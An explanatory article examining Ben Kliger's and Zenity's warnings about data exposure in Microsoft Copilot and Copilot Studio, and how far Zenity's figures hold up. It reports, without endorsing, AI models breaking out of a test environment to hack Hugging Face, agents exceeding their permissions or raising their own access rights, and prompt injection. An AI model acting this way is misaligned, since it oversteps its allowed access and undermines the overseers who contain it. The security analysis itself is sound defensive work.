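# Ben Kliger on the security risks of Microsoft Copilot and Copilot Studio

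## Who is Ben Kliger, and what is his warning about enterprise copilots?

Ben Kliger is the co-founder and chief executive of Zenity, an Israeli company that sells security software for AI assistants and agents in large businesses. Since late 2023 he has warned about enterprise copilots, which are AI assistants connected to a company's own documents, mail and business systems. He says these assistants expose sensitive data when employees share them too widely or give them more access than a task needs. He focuses mainly on Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio. He wants companies to adopt both under security controls, which Zenity sells, rather than ban them.

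### The two Microsoft products

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a ready-made assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An employee types a request, and the assistant answers from the web and from the emails, chats, documents and meetings that the employee can access. It can summarize a long email thread or draft a job description. Microsoft states that Copilot shows people only data they already have permission to see. That protects a company about as well as its existing permissions do. Microsoft offers separate tools for cleaning up overshared file sites and for limiting which sites Copilot can search.

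Copilot Studio is a tool for building custom assistants, which Microsoft calls agents and Kliger has at various times called bots, custom copilots and agents. The maker (the person who builds one) describes the assistant in plain language and picks the documents and databases it may draw on. The maker can also attach connectors, which link the assistant to other systems, and then publish it to Teams, a website, a mobile app or Facebook. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview*, none of this requires developers or data scientists. The assistant can answer questions, and it can also start a task without a request when an outside event triggers it. Microsoft 365 Copilot also contains a simpler builder, behind a "Create agent" button. The University of Texas' *What is Copilot Studio?* lists what that version lacks, including premium connectors and complex workflows.

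The main security difference between the products is who makes the decisions. Microsoft designs Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the customer's permissions limit what each user can see. In Copilot Studio, a single employee may decide which systems an assistant reaches, whose access rights it uses and who can open it. Under Microsoft's terms, an agent is "your own product or service", and the customer is solely responsible for its design and implementation.

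Copilot Studio is a low-code platform, software that lets people build applications from menus, forms and plain-language instructions instead of code. In *How One Startup Is Trying to Revolutionize the Low-Code/No-Code Industry*, Abo quotes Kliger describing such tools as technologies that "empower everyone to become a developer". They were already popular before generative AI was added to them. In Zenity's *Enabling the Future and Security of Business-Led Innovation*, from October 2024, Kliger cited Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's figure of 48 million monthly users for Power Platform, Microsoft's family of low-code tools.

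### From Microsoft to Zenity

Kliger spent five and a half years at Microsoft, first as a product manager in cloud security and then as the manager of a group of product managers, according to Globes' *Following in the footsteps of Wiz*. Michael Bargury worked in the same division. In an interview for Pulse 2.0's *Zenity*, Kliger recalled that employees across Microsoft were building apps and automations "outside the purview of IT". He said many of these were poorly configured and had access to sensitive internal data, and that the company had trouble securing them. His account explains where his view comes from, but it is weak evidence for that view because he gave no counts and described no incident.

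Kliger also said in M12's *Founders Feature* (2025), an interview with Microsoft's venture capital fund, that when business users built things security teams could not see, the usual response was to block them. He left Microsoft in 2021 and founded Zenity with Bargury that year to protect low-code applications. Bargury became chief technology officer and has presented the company's research at security conferences. Their statements are worth distinguishing because Kliger mostly argues from how companies work and Bargury from attacks he has carried out.

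### The argument

The core of Kliger's warning predates copilots. In Vertex Holdings' *Take V* (2022), an interview with one of Zenity's investors, he called low-code tools "a new wave of shadow IT", meaning software that staff use without the IT department's oversight. He also argued that security staff would have to enable such tools. When copilots arrived, he told Pulse 2.0 that they represent "the same type of motion as low-code" because both bring people with no development skills closer to the technology. He told M12 that Zenity's move from low-code applications to AI agents "was not a pivot".

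Early in 2024, Kliger told the podcast host Brett, in *Securing Citizen Development*, that Gartner, a market research firm, expected people who aren't professional developers to do 75% of enterprise development by 2025. This claim looks too strong. A Zenity press release from July 2024 credits Gartner with a different forecast, that 70% of new enterprise applications would use low-code or no-code technology by 2025. Professional developers use those tools too, as Kliger himself has pointed out, so the forecast in the release does not imply that amateurs write most corporate software. But his argument only requires that many untrained people build things that touch company data, which Copilot Studio is designed to let them do.

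In Security Boulevard's *The Biggest Risks of AI Apps, Agents and Copilots* (2024), Kliger wrote that less technical staff can quickly build agents "without the guardrails afforded by the software development lifecycle". Before a development team releases software, other people normally examine the design, test the program and run automated tools over it. Someone in accounting who assembles an assistant in an afternoon has no such process, so the assistant skips security review.

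Kliger argues that a company can't rely on its existing scanners to catch the faults afterwards, because there is mostly no code for them to scan. A conventional scanner searches source code for known dangerous patterns, usually as one stage in the automated pipeline that takes code from developer to release. A custom assistant consists largely of settings: its instructions, its connections and who may use it. He described this to Pulse 2.0 as a world with no code to scan and no pipelines.

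A decent objection to this step comes from another market research firm. Forrester's *Low-Code Development Requires A Security Rethink* found that low-code applications can be *more* secure than conventionally written ones. The platform's vendor does much of the work of preventing classic coding errors, such as those that let an attacker slip commands into a database query, so a security review has less to cover. Kliger's case still holds in a narrower form. If the vendor handles the coding errors, the remaining faults are the ones he talks about most, which lie in choices the vendor cannot make for the customer, above all who may open an assistant and whose access rights it uses.

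The last step in Kliger's argument is that security teams do not know what exists. After appearing on stage at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, in May 2025, he wrote on Zenity's blog that "most organizations have no idea how many AI Agents they're running", what the agents do or what data they touch. He offered no survey or count in support. The claim also doesn't follow from the lack of code alone, because a company could get the list some other way. According to the same post, Zenity's own product does this by connecting to Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot through existing interfaces. Whether Kliger is right therefore depends on how many companies have collected the available information.

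The closest Kliger comes to giving evidence in his interviews is a customer story. He told Pulse 2.0 that Zenity's largest deployment, at an unnamed Fortune 100 technology firm, helps to manage up to a million or more agents, apps, bots and automations. The firm identified 90,000 vulnerabilities and fixed or reduced 80,000 of them within three months. This supports the idea that a very large company can have a lot of employee-built software with unaddressed faults, but it is weak evidence about ordinary companies. Even if every vulnerability were in a different item, only about 9% of the items would have had one. That is far below the 60% or more that Zenity reported from its own 2024 research, though the two figures may not count the same things.

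In the Build post, Kliger urged security teams to get involved early, "not to block adoption" but to put controls in place from the start. His 2024 BetaNews article, *Securing AI copilots is critical*, opens with time savings and a survey in which 70% of users reported being more productive, and ends by saying that companies don't have to choose between security and efficiency. This position is reasonable, and he has held it since 2022. It is also the only position that suits his business, since a company that bans copilots doesn't need a product to secure them.

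### From sharing to action

Microsoft unveiled Copilot Studio on November 15, 2023, and Zenity announced a product for it a week later. Kliger's post on Zenity's blog grouped the risks into data leakage, oversharing and a lack of visibility. His example was an accounting assistant that uses its maker's credentials to look up budget figures in a database, no matter who is asking. In the company's press release, Zenity (2023), Bargury ranked data leakage as the number one threat, while Kliger said customers wanted visibility and guardrails. In Zenity's *A Year in the Life*, Kliger reviewed the year and described custom copilots as "over-permissioned, under-authenticated" and open to simple prompt injections, text that makes an assistant follow an attacker's instructions. The worry at this stage was mostly that custom assistants could reveal information to the wrong people.

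By May 2024 he had moved on to Microsoft's ready-made assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. It needed plugins to fetch live information from outside services, and employees could add existing ones or build their own, so the product now had parts that Microsoft hadn't designed. In Zenity (2024), the release announcing a product to address this, Kliger named the risks as "third-party access, embedded credentials and risky dependencies". The BetaNews article of the same year used the term "shadow software development" for building plugins without administrators' approval, and it already described a hypothetical bank's copilot acting autonomously on a user's behalf.

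By Microsoft's Build conference in May 2025, Kliger was writing mainly about the actions AI systems take. He described systems "now acting on our behalf", which work across tools, departments and other agents and change with every prompt. In 2026 he said in CIO Influence's *Zenity Extends AI Agent Security and Governance to Claude Enterprise* that the challenge "is no longer what an AI model says" but what an agent can do. That remark accompanied a product for Anthropic's Claude and was not about Copilot, but it plainly applies to any assistant that can take actions.

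In August 2026, Kliger supported his warning with an incident that did not involve Copilot. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gordon (2026), in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round to police AI*, reports that Kliger called it "an industry-defining moment" that showed the need to secure agents' actions and autonomy. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can do damage nobody asked for, but weak evidence about Copilot Studio, where his first example was an employee who leaves the wrong setting in place.

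The change of emphasis affects how Kliger's claims can be checked. An assistant's settings show whether it is overshared or runs on its maker's credentials, but not whether it will misuse a permission it legitimately holds, which depends on what it does while running. The change also matched changes in Zenity's product line. Each of the four statements, from November 2023 to the 2026 remark, appeared in material promoting a Zenity product. Zenity may have built its products in response to the dangers, or Kliger may have fitted his warnings to the products. The dates alone don't show which.

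### What Kliger stands to gain

Zenity sells the remedy for the problem Kliger describes. He told Brett that its target customers are roughly the thousand largest American companies and that it pitches to their heads of security, who are also the likely readers of his articles. In the same interview, he said that Zenity does not try to scare people into buying. His tone mostly fits that claim, though in the November 2023 post he joked about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, before turning to "massive security ramifications".

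On August 3, 2026, Zenity announced a $125 million funding round led by the investment firm Norwest. In the announcement, Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million to Secure the Era of 1 Billion AI* (2026), Zenity said its revenue had tripled in each of the past two years. Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C as AI agent security startup accelerates* puts total funding at about $185 million and reports that some employees and founders could sell around $10 million of shares in the round. The size of Zenity's market depends in part on how seriously large companies take warnings like Kliger's. He told Gordon that he saw a rare chance to "build a massive company in a massive category".

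His ties to Microsoft are less usual for a critic. M12, Microsoft's venture fund, led a strategic investment in Zenity in July 2024. In the press release, Zenity (2024), Kliger said the money would help the two companies work on "a joint go-to-market strategy", a shared plan for selling to customers they have in common. An M12 partner said in the same release that seeing Zenity's impact inside Microsoft had helped persuade the fund to invest. A year later, Kliger credited the partnership with supporting Zenity's sales. TechIntelPro's *Zenity Enhances Copilot Studio with Secure AI Agent Integration* (2025) describes how Zenity built its controls directly into Copilot Studio in September 2025. The August 2026 announcement does not name M12 among that round's investors.

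Kliger sells a remedy, so he has a reason to make the danger look large and common, but he also sells alongside Microsoft, which gives him a reason to want Copilot widely used and perhaps to blame customers' settings before Microsoft's design. Despite the partnership, Zenity's researchers publicly demonstrated attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, within weeks of the M12 investment. The company then released a product to counter them. Kliger told Calcalist that the lab's research "directly feeds back into our product".

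Kliger may still be right. People who sell security software see inside many companies and often find real faults before anyone else does. Anyone can check a statement about how Copilot Studio handles credentials against Microsoft's documentation or in a test account. His statements about how common the faults are call for more caution, because they rest largely on Zenity's own counts, which outsiders cannot repeat without access to the same companies' systems.

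## How can an assistant built in good faith expose company data, and what does Kliger recommend?

The exposure Kliger describes often happens without an attacker, when an employee builds something useful and shares it, and colleagues can then read data they shouldn't. In his BetaNews article, he blamed plugins that "grant too many people too much access". That phrase combines two faults: too many people have access, and the access is too broad. These have different causes, so a company that fixes one may still have the other.

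One cause is faulty file permissions. Microsoft 365 Copilot relies on a company's existing permissions, so it can draw on files that somebody shared too widely years ago. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* describes an employee who changes departments but keeps access to the old department's data, which Copilot can then include in its answers. The employee could have opened those files before Copilot arrived, but would have had to know they existed and look for them. The main remedy is to correct the permissions. Microsoft also recommends rules that stop Copilot from processing highly confidential files. It advises customers to trust AI only with "information you could afford to expose", which is odd advice because Copilot's main attraction is that it can read a company's mail and documents.

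The other fault is in how a custom assistant logs in to other systems. With maker credentials, it uses its maker's access rights for every user. Microsoft warns that a user might then retrieve information or take actions that only the maker's account permits. Data can be exposed this way even when the company's file permissions are set correctly.

In Zenity's November 2023 post, Kliger explained how a maker ends up in this position. His accounting assistant has to log in to a database. The maker can require each colleague to log in with a personal account, or can enter one set of login details for everybody. Kliger said makers more often choose the shared login, though he gave no count. It is less work, and he said connections to SQL databases and to Microsoft's Azure cloud used a shared login by default.

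Duffy (2026), a maker posting on Microsoft's support forum, did this for an ordinary reason. Duffy had read-only access to ServiceNow, a system that companies use for support tickets and similar records, and wanted an assistant to use that access to answer colleagues' questions. A coworker knew to select "maker-provided credentials", and the assistant then worked. This may have been entirely appropriate, since the colleagues may all have been entitled to see the records. But a maker who selects the setting to get an assistant working has little reason to think of it as a security decision.

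### A worked example

Suppose a maker can read 10,000 files, connects an assistant to all of them and shares it with 5,000 colleagues, each of whom should see only 200 of the files. These numbers are hypothetical. The table shows what each person can reach through the assistant. Its second row assumes the company's permissions are too loose, so each colleague can already open 1,000 of the files.

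| Whose credentials the assistant uses | Who can ask | Files each person can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own, with correct permissions | 5,000 colleagues | 200 |
| The user's own, with loose permissions | 5,000 colleagues | 1,000 |
| The maker's | 5,000 colleagues | 10,000 |
| The maker's, with no login | Anyone with the link | 10,000 |
| The user's own, with no login | Anyone with the link | None, because the connection fails |

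If each file that each colleague can read counts as one grant of access, the company intended 1 million grants. Loose permissions raise the number to 5 million, and running the assistant on its maker's credentials raises it to 50 million. Cleaning up the colleagues' permissions does not reduce the 50 million, because the assistant doesn't check those permissions. Switching the assistant to the users' own credentials reduces the number, but only to 5 million if the permissions are still loose.

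The figures are upper limits. A maker who connects the assistant to one folder of 300 files exposes only those 300, no matter how many others the maker can read. Colleagues also have to ask a question that brings up a file they shouldn't see, and most will never try.

Removing the login matters much more under maker credentials, as the last two rows show. Microsoft warns that tools which need the user's credentials stop working if a maker turns off login, so that combination fails safely. With maker credentials, the assistant doesn't need to identify the user, and the possible audience grows from 5,000 employees to anyone with the link. The same Microsoft page states that an assistant without login can only reach public information. That is hard to reconcile with maker credentials, and Microsoft's security researchers warn that such an assistant might reveal internal information through its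 actions or knowledge sources.

Maker credentials also make a leak harder to investigate. Kliger pointed out in BetaNews that when someone else uses the assistant, "it looks like it's you". The database in the example would record 5,000 people's requests under one name.

Kliger exaggerated, though, when he described this setting as "sharing credentials across the enterprise". Users can do only what the assistant's connections allow, which might be a single search of a single table, and they don't receive the maker's password. But Microsoft agrees with him that the setting can help an attacker move from one system to another.

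As a middle course, Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* suggests that a maker whose assistant fails for colleagues could run it under a shared account that belongs to no individual. This works if all 5,000 colleagues should see the same 200 files, because the account can be limited to those files. If colleagues should each see a different 200, each must log in individually.

### What the defaults are now

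Kliger put much of the blame on default settings. He wrote in BetaNews that, by default, a new plugin or bot acted under its maker's identity. Soon after Copilot Studio's launch, Zenity's Andrew Silberman reported in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerabilities* that a new assistant required no login by default, so anyone with the link could use it.

Microsoft's current documentation describes different defaults. Microsoft states that a new assistant starts with these settings:

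- The login mode is "Authenticate with Microsoft".
- Connectors and flows (automated sequences of steps) use "End user credentials".
- The assistant is shared with no one.

Copilot Studio scans each assistant before publication. It warns a maker who has chosen "No authentication", switched to "Maker-provided credentials" or shared the assistant with everyone in the organization. The maker can go ahead anyway unless an administrator has forbidden the change.

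Microsoft turned login on by default for new assistants fairly early; it was already on when the documentation still called them copilots. Older "classic" chatbots still start without login.

Which credentials tools use by default is less clear, because Microsoft's security researchers described the default in two ways in their February 2026 post. They wrote that makers might leave maker authentication on "because it is the default setting of certain tools", but a few lines later they wrote that tools use end-user credentials by default. According to the current documentation, connectors and flows start with the user's credentials. Microsoft doesn't name the "certain tools", which may be older ones. Both kinds of credentials are listed as "enabled" by default on a separate Microsoft page, but this means only that makers can choose either kind.

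Kliger's description of the defaults is therefore out of date for connectors and flows in a new assistant. It may still apply to older assistants, since a new default doesn't normally change saved settings. Silberman also objected early on that transcripts from every assistant sat in one shared table that many people could read, but by default Microsoft now gives only administrators the role for viewing transcripts.

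### Connectors, stored passwords and Kliger's remedies

Kliger was also worried about connectors that nobody has reviewed. Microsoft announced thousands of ready-made ones in May 2024, and employees can keep the ones they build in a central store. Kliger called this store a potential "black box" for security staff. He warned that a connector may pull in more sensitive data than a question requires, or may contain malicious software that becomes part of the company's workflow. He cited no case of a malicious connector.

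Kliger's phrase "embedded credentials" could cover both maker credentials and stored passwords, but the two are different problems. A maker testing an assistant may paste a password or an access key directly into its logic and forget to remove it. Anyone who can view the assistant's design can then copy the secret and use it without going through the assistant. Microsoft advises keeping secrets in Azure Key Vault, its storage service for secrets, and having the assistant fetch them when it runs.

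In BetaNews, Kliger recommends that a company first catalogue its copilots and plugins and learn their business purpose. It should then rank them by risk, looking for those that are overshared, contain embedded credentials or access sensitive data. Finally, it should set up automatic responses that quarantine, repair or delete anything that puts data at risk.

The ranking is the most useful part, because each of these faults makes the others more dangerous. In the worked example, using the maker's credentials would hardly matter if the maker had shared the assistant with only two teammates who could already read all 10,000 files. Sharing it with all 5,000 colleagues would be harmless if the assistant used each colleague's own credentials and the permissions were correct. A security team that looked at either setting alone would waste time on assistants that pose little danger.

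Automatic repair is riskier than Kliger's article suggests. Microsoft lets administrators forbid maker credentials across an environment, which is a group of assistants that share one set of rules. Every affected assistant then switches at once to its users' credentials. But an assistant that runs on a schedule fails because it has no user to log in. Microsoft's security researchers recommend confirming with the owner that a setting is a mistake before changing it. That is slower, but it seems right unless there is an open leak. Automatic quarantine is easier to defend than automatic deletion because someone can reverse it.

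### Microsoft's list of ten

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender research team published a list of ten misconfigurations it says it has seen in customers' custom assistants. The table compares them with the faults Kliger named in the BetaNews article and the November 2023 post.

| Microsoft's misconfiguration | Named by Kliger? | Microsoft's main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with the whole organization or broad groups | Yes | Sharing limits, warning to the maker |
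| No login | Yes | Required login, warning to the maker |
| Direct web requests that bypass connectors | No | Policies on which connectors makers may use |
| Emails that could carry data out | Only as data leakage in general | Limits on email actions, runtime protection |
| Unused assistants, actions and connections | No | Inventory |
| Maker credentials | Yes | Ban on maker credentials, warning to the maker |
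| Passwords or keys in the assistant | Yes | Azure Key Vault |
| Poorly maintained Model Context Protocol tools | Partly, as unreviewed connectors | Policies on which connectors makers may use |
| No instructions for an assistant that plans its own steps | No | Guidance for makers, built-in filters |
| Orphaned assistants | No | Inventory, quarantine |

The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Kliger's articles don't name it because they were published before it came out.

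The list supports the core of Kliger's argument well. Microsoft has no obvious reason to invent faults in how customers use its product, and its researchers, like Kliger, describe makers taking small, well-meant shortcuts that become security gaps. In their opening example, someone on a support team connects a help-desk assistant to a company database and decides it doesn't need a login, because only employees are supposed to use it. The researchers count more than half of the ten faults in that one assistant. They also write that security teams rarely get a signal when somebody creates such an assistant, which supports Kliger's claim about visibility.

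But the Defender team, like Zenity, works on a product that finds these faults, and its post gives a Defender search for each one. The post is evidence that the faults occur in real companies, but it gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common they are.

Orphaned assistants are the fault Kliger missed that matters most for his own remedies. An assistant becomes orphaned when its owner leaves the company or loses their account. It may keep running and reading data with nobody left to explain its purpose or approve a repair. A catalogue that records each assistant's purpose but not its current owner will therefore become less useful as people leave. Unused assistants pose a similar problem, because one that nobody has opened for months can still answer if someone finds it. Microsoft's searches look for published assistants that have been dormant for 30 days.

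Direct web requests let a maker type a web address into an assistant and send data there without the checks that a connector applies, so a company can review every connector and still miss them. Microsoft suggests allowing these requests where makers experiment and restricting them where finished assistants run.

Kliger's list includes some risks that Microsoft's does not. None of Microsoft's ten entries covers connectors that contain malicious software. Microsoft's list also omits the loose file permissions that lead to oversharing in Microsoft 365 Copilot, because it deals only with custom assistants.

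### Whether built-in controls are enough

When Kliger wrote in 2024, a separate product had less competition from Microsoft than it has now. At its Build conference a year later, Microsoft (2025) announced that administrators could block individual assistants, require login and require users' own credentials for connectors. The last two controls were still in "preview", Microsoft's term for features released for testing before they are final.

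The ban on maker credentials took longer to finish. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM566997* (2026) dates the ban's preview to September 2025 and its general release to August 2026. A Microsoft notice that itelio reproduced confirms that the ban is off unless an administrator turns it on.

Administrators can also cap how many people may use each assistant and forbid sharing with groups. Microsoft sets no maximum by default. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, from November 2026, describes policies that allow only approved connectors and block all others.

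Microsoft's strictest login requirement, which was still in preview in June 2026, stops any published assistant that doesn't comply from responding until its maker fixes it. Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"* advises administrators to count the affected assistants first, using a standalone inventory tool called the Copilot Studio Kit. It also warns that under the milder setting, a stranger may still see the maker's greeting before the login prompt takes effect.

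Microsoft's controls can do most of what Kliger recommends. A company can use them to list its assistants, require login, ban maker credentials, restrict connectors and quarantine assistants it doesn't trust. Microsoft's inventory and security scan also look at settings, which weakens the argument that Zenity's *Securing Enterprise Copilots* bases on the limits of code scanners.

The better argument for a separate product is that Microsoft's controls take work and sometimes money to use. Microsoft's November 2026 guide divides the job among the administrators for environments, identities and data protection, among others, and some of the protections it describes cover only certain kinds of assistant. Automatic detection of misconfigured assistants was still a preview feature in Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, and it requires extra licences and the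 cooperation of two administrators. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that any customer can see the identity Microsoft now gives every new assistant, but that rules about when an assistant may log in require more expensive licences. Pluto Security, another security vendor, argues that Copilot Studio still leaves most security decisions to makers, with permissive settings in most places. Its point about makers is fair, but the three defaults above count against its claim about permissive settings.

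In September 2025, Microsoft conceded that its built-in protections "may not be enough" for organizations with advanced security needs. It let customers connect Defender, another company's product or their own software to check an assistant's actions as it runs. This supports buying runtime protection, though such protection deals with attacks more than with the settings Kliger warned about early on.

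For those settings, there is less reason to buy a separate product than there was in 2024. A company that builds assistants only in Copilot Studio, and has administrators with time to configure it, should probably turn on Microsoft's controls first and see what risks remain. Zenity is more useful to a company that has thousands of old assistants to sort through, or whose employees also build on other vendors' platforms, which Microsoft's Copilot Studio settings don't govern. In either case, someone still has to ask the assistant's owner whether 5,000 people need it, because that can't be determined by scanning its settings.

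## How far can Zenity's figures be trusted?

Zenity's figures are good evidence that employees at large companies build a lot of software with faulty settings. They are much weaker evidence about custom assistants, which make up a small part of what Zenity counted. Some of the best-known numbers also changed meaning as Zenity and the press repeated them.

### What the 2024 survey counted

On September 10, 2024, Zenity announced its report, *The State of Enterprise Copilots & Low-Code Development in 2024*. The press release, which appears in CIO Influence's *Zenity Research Finds 62 Percent of Copilots and Low-Code Apps Contain Security Vulnerabilities*, gave these averages for a large enterprise:

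- nearly 80,000 apps and copilots built outside the normal development process
- roughly 50,000 vulnerabilities in them (Zenity's exact figure was 49,438)
- more than 2,600 active custom copilots, 63% of them overshared
- upwards of 6,200 guests (outsiders with accounts on the company's systems) who had privileged access

Most of these items are not AI assistants. The 2,600 custom copilots are about 3% of the total, and the rest are apps and automations built on platforms such as Power Platform, Salesforce and Zapier. These apps can still handle sensitive data. Don Willits and Michael Bargury's *Scaling AppSec With an SDL for Citizen Development* describes one at Microsoft that collected proof of COVID vaccination from people entering its buildings. Even if every assistant in the survey were faultless, the 62% would fall by only about three percentage points, so we can't tell from it whether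 assistants are safer or more dangerous than other employee-built software.

Zenity's later wording hides this. Intel Capital's funding announcement, *Zenity Raises $38M Series B Funding Round to Secure Agentic AI*, restated the count as nearly 80,000 "AI agents, apps, and automations". By February 2025, Zenity's home page, *Secure AI Agents Everywhere*, applied the 62% to "agents and apps". A reader could easily conclude that a typical large company had tens of thousands of AI agents.

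Zenity disclosed little about the sample. The release describes the data as "surveyed and gathered from many of the world's largest organizations" in five industries, and Zenity's download page for the report says the work took place over the previous year. Neither gives the number of organizations, how Zenity chose them or whether they were its customers. They were probably customers or companies trying the product, because counting tens of thousands of apps requires access to a company's systems. This could bias the results either way. Companies that suspect a problem are more likely to call Zenity, but those that have used its product for a while should have fewer faults left.

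The average may also be unrepresentative because companies differ much in size. Kliger has described one customer with about a million items. In a hypothetical sample of 20 companies, that customer alone would add 50,000 to the average, and most of the others could have far fewer than 80,000.

### Whether 62% of apps are affected

Zenity states on its home page that 62.1% of agents and apps have "at least one security violation". That figure seems to come from dividing a company's 49,438 vulnerabilities by its roughly 79,600 apps, which gives 62.1 vulnerabilities per 100 apps. This equals the percentage of apps with a vulnerability only if no app has more than one.

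The affected apps in Zenity's survey are unlikely to have had only one vulnerability each. In their February 2026 list of ten faults, Microsoft's security researchers counted more than half in a single assistant. If the affected apps averaged two vulnerabilities each, only 31% of apps would be affected, or 21% if they averaged three.

A more charitable explanation is that Zenity may have counted affected apps and called the total "vulnerabilities". In that case the 62% is right, and the true number of vulnerabilities is higher than 49,438. A separate count of affected apps would show whether this happened, but neither the press release nor Zenity's pages promoting the report give one.

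It is also unclear how bad a fault had to be to count, because Zenity gave nearly the same percentage for quite different claims. In July 2024, when it announced the investment from Microsoft's venture fund, Zenity said that over 60% of apps contained "serious security vulnerabilities", such as passwords stored in the app or bots exposed to the public internet. It dropped the word "serious" in its September release. In its webinar about the report, it used an even broader term, "security violation", which could cover any departure from a rule.

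Zenity sorted the faults using a public list of ten low-code risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues common software weaknesses. The three largest groups were misuse of access rights, login failures and poor handling of data and passwords. Using a public list makes the categories easy to inspect, although Bargury leads the OWASP project that wrote it. But the categories don't show how Zenity decided what to count, so an outsider still can't tell whether an assistant that a company deliberately shared with all its staff, for example to answer questions about holidays, would count as overshared.

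### The customer with a million items

The large deployment that Kliger described to Pulse 2.0 had about 9 faults per 100 items, far fewer than the 62 per 100 in the survey. If the survey included this firm, the other companies must have averaged more than 62.

Several things could explain the gap. Zenity may have applied stricter counting rules at that firm or scanned fewer platforms there. The firm may have cleaned up some of its apps before the count, or its employees may build a lot of simple automations with little to misconfigure. Zenity has published too little about either count to favor one explanation.

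Zenity's founders have given similar accounts elsewhere with different numbers. *What Application Security Within Shadow IT Looks Like* (Bargury, 2024) describes a team of two at an unnamed company. The other accounts in the table concern Microsoft's internal program, which uses Zenity's product. The abstract is from Willits and Bargury's presentation of the program at BlueHat, Microsoft's security conference.

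| Account | Items | Faults found | Faults fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kliger, unnamed Fortune 100 technology firm | About 1 million | 90,000 | 80,000 | 3 months |
| Bargury, unnamed company | – | 80,000 | 70,000 | 90 days |
| Microsoft, conference abstract | – | – | Over 50,000 | 3 months |
| Microsoft, later blog post | 1.7 million | – | 95% | 4 months |

These could all be the same company, since Microsoft is a very large technology firm and its program also relied on two or three dedicated staff. But neither founder named the customer in the first two rows, and the numbers don't match well enough to be sure.

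Microsoft's program is the best outside support for Zenity's figures. Willits, a Microsoft security architect, described real faults in his employer's systems, and companies rarely discuss such faults in public. The support isn't fully independent, because Zenity's scanner found the faults and Microsoft's fund has invested in Zenity.

According to Willits and Bargury, software automatically repaired about a quarter of the faults the scanner flagged. For the others, makers had 30 days to fix the problem or give a business reason for leaving it, such as a need to let guests run an app. If a maker did neither, Microsoft deleted the item. Willits wrote that some flagged violations are false positives, and he acknowledged that makers could abuse the option to justify leaving a fault unfixed.

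The items a scanner counts therefore still need to be checked, and some will turn out to be harmless. Kliger's 80,000 may likewise include apps that were never dangerous, and some of the "fixes" may have been deletions of apps that nobody used any more.

### Numbers that changed in the retelling

The 63% figure has appeared with at least three meanings. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy* reported Zenity's claim that a large American enterprise has 3,000 Copilot Studio bots and that 63% of them are "discoverable online". The day before Zenity announced its report, The Daily Telegraph (2024) wrote that the public could operate 63% of private business chatbots. In its own release, Zenity then described 63% of custom copilots as "overshared to members of both the enterprise and the public".

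The stronger wording of Zenity's finding came before the more careful wording in the release. OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024), a log of news coverage, dates the PC Gamer story to August 9, a month earlier. Reporters may have misunderstood an early version of the figure, or Zenity may have chosen more careful words later.

An assistant that every employee can open may be invisible to outsiders, and a customer-service assistant is supposed to be public. PC Gamer nevertheless concluded that the average Fortune 500 company had about 2,000 bots ready to give away confidential information.

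Zenity's own research makes that conclusion hard to believe. If each of the 500 companies had 1,890 discoverable bots (63% of 3,000), there would be about 945,000 in total. Bargury told reporters that his team's scan of the internet had found "tens of thousands". The scan could have missed many bots, but it would have had to miss around nine in ten or more. It is more likely that most of the 63% were shared too widely inside their companies. Gestalt IT erred in the opposite direction, reporting that Zenity had found just over 3,000 exposed bots in all.

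The figures for guests may not conflict. The press release gives a figure of 6,200 guests with privileged access, while Kliger has written of 8,641 "instances" of guest access. One guest can have access to several apps, so both could be correct, at about 1.4 instances per guest. Zenity hasn't explained how the two are related. As Microsoft's program found, some guests have a good reason for their access.

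### The claim about super admins

Kliger made a clearer mistake in his BetaNews article. He wrote that, according to Microsoft research he didn't name, "over half of Copilot identities are super admins" and most permissions carry a high risk. A super admin account has access to everything, so this would mean that most copilots could read or change anything in a company's systems.

Both figures appear in Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), and close together in an accompanying infographic, *How do cloud permission risks impact your organization?* (2023). But the report is about cloud computing in general and doesn't mention Copilot. Microsoft examined accounts on its own Azure cloud and on those of Amazon and Google, using more than 500 risk assessments. Ten times as many of the accounts belonged to software, such as scripts and virtual machines, as to people.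 In 2024, Microsoft repeated the finding as one about "cloud identities".

The second half of Kliger's sentence also needs context. Microsoft's report found that more than half of the 40,000 permissions that can be granted on these clouds are high-risk. That figure covers all available permissions, whether or not anyone has granted them to a copilot.

Kliger probably misremembered the source or shortened it carelessly. Excessive permissions are a real problem, and the same Microsoft report found that accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held. But the super-admin figure provides no evidence about Copilot.

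### Newer surveys

Most of the figures from 2025 and 2026 come from surveys of security staff about AI agents, whereas Zenity's 2024 research counted items. The survey Kliger has promoted is *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Zenity paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The survey received 445 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025.

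The main finding was that 53% of organizations said their agents exceed intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", while 8% said this never happens. In the press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), Kliger described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't answer "never", which is 92% of organizations. But that includes the 39% who didn't answer "occasionally" or "sometimes" either, and "occasionally" is much weaker than "routine".

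The violations also vary in seriousness. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the examples of a purchasing agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one to ask for a quote, and an IT agent that raises its own access rights while trying to fix a problem. A company would want to know about both, but the second is far more dangerous. These violations are a different problem from the oversharing in the 2024 survey, so the two sets of results can't show a trend.

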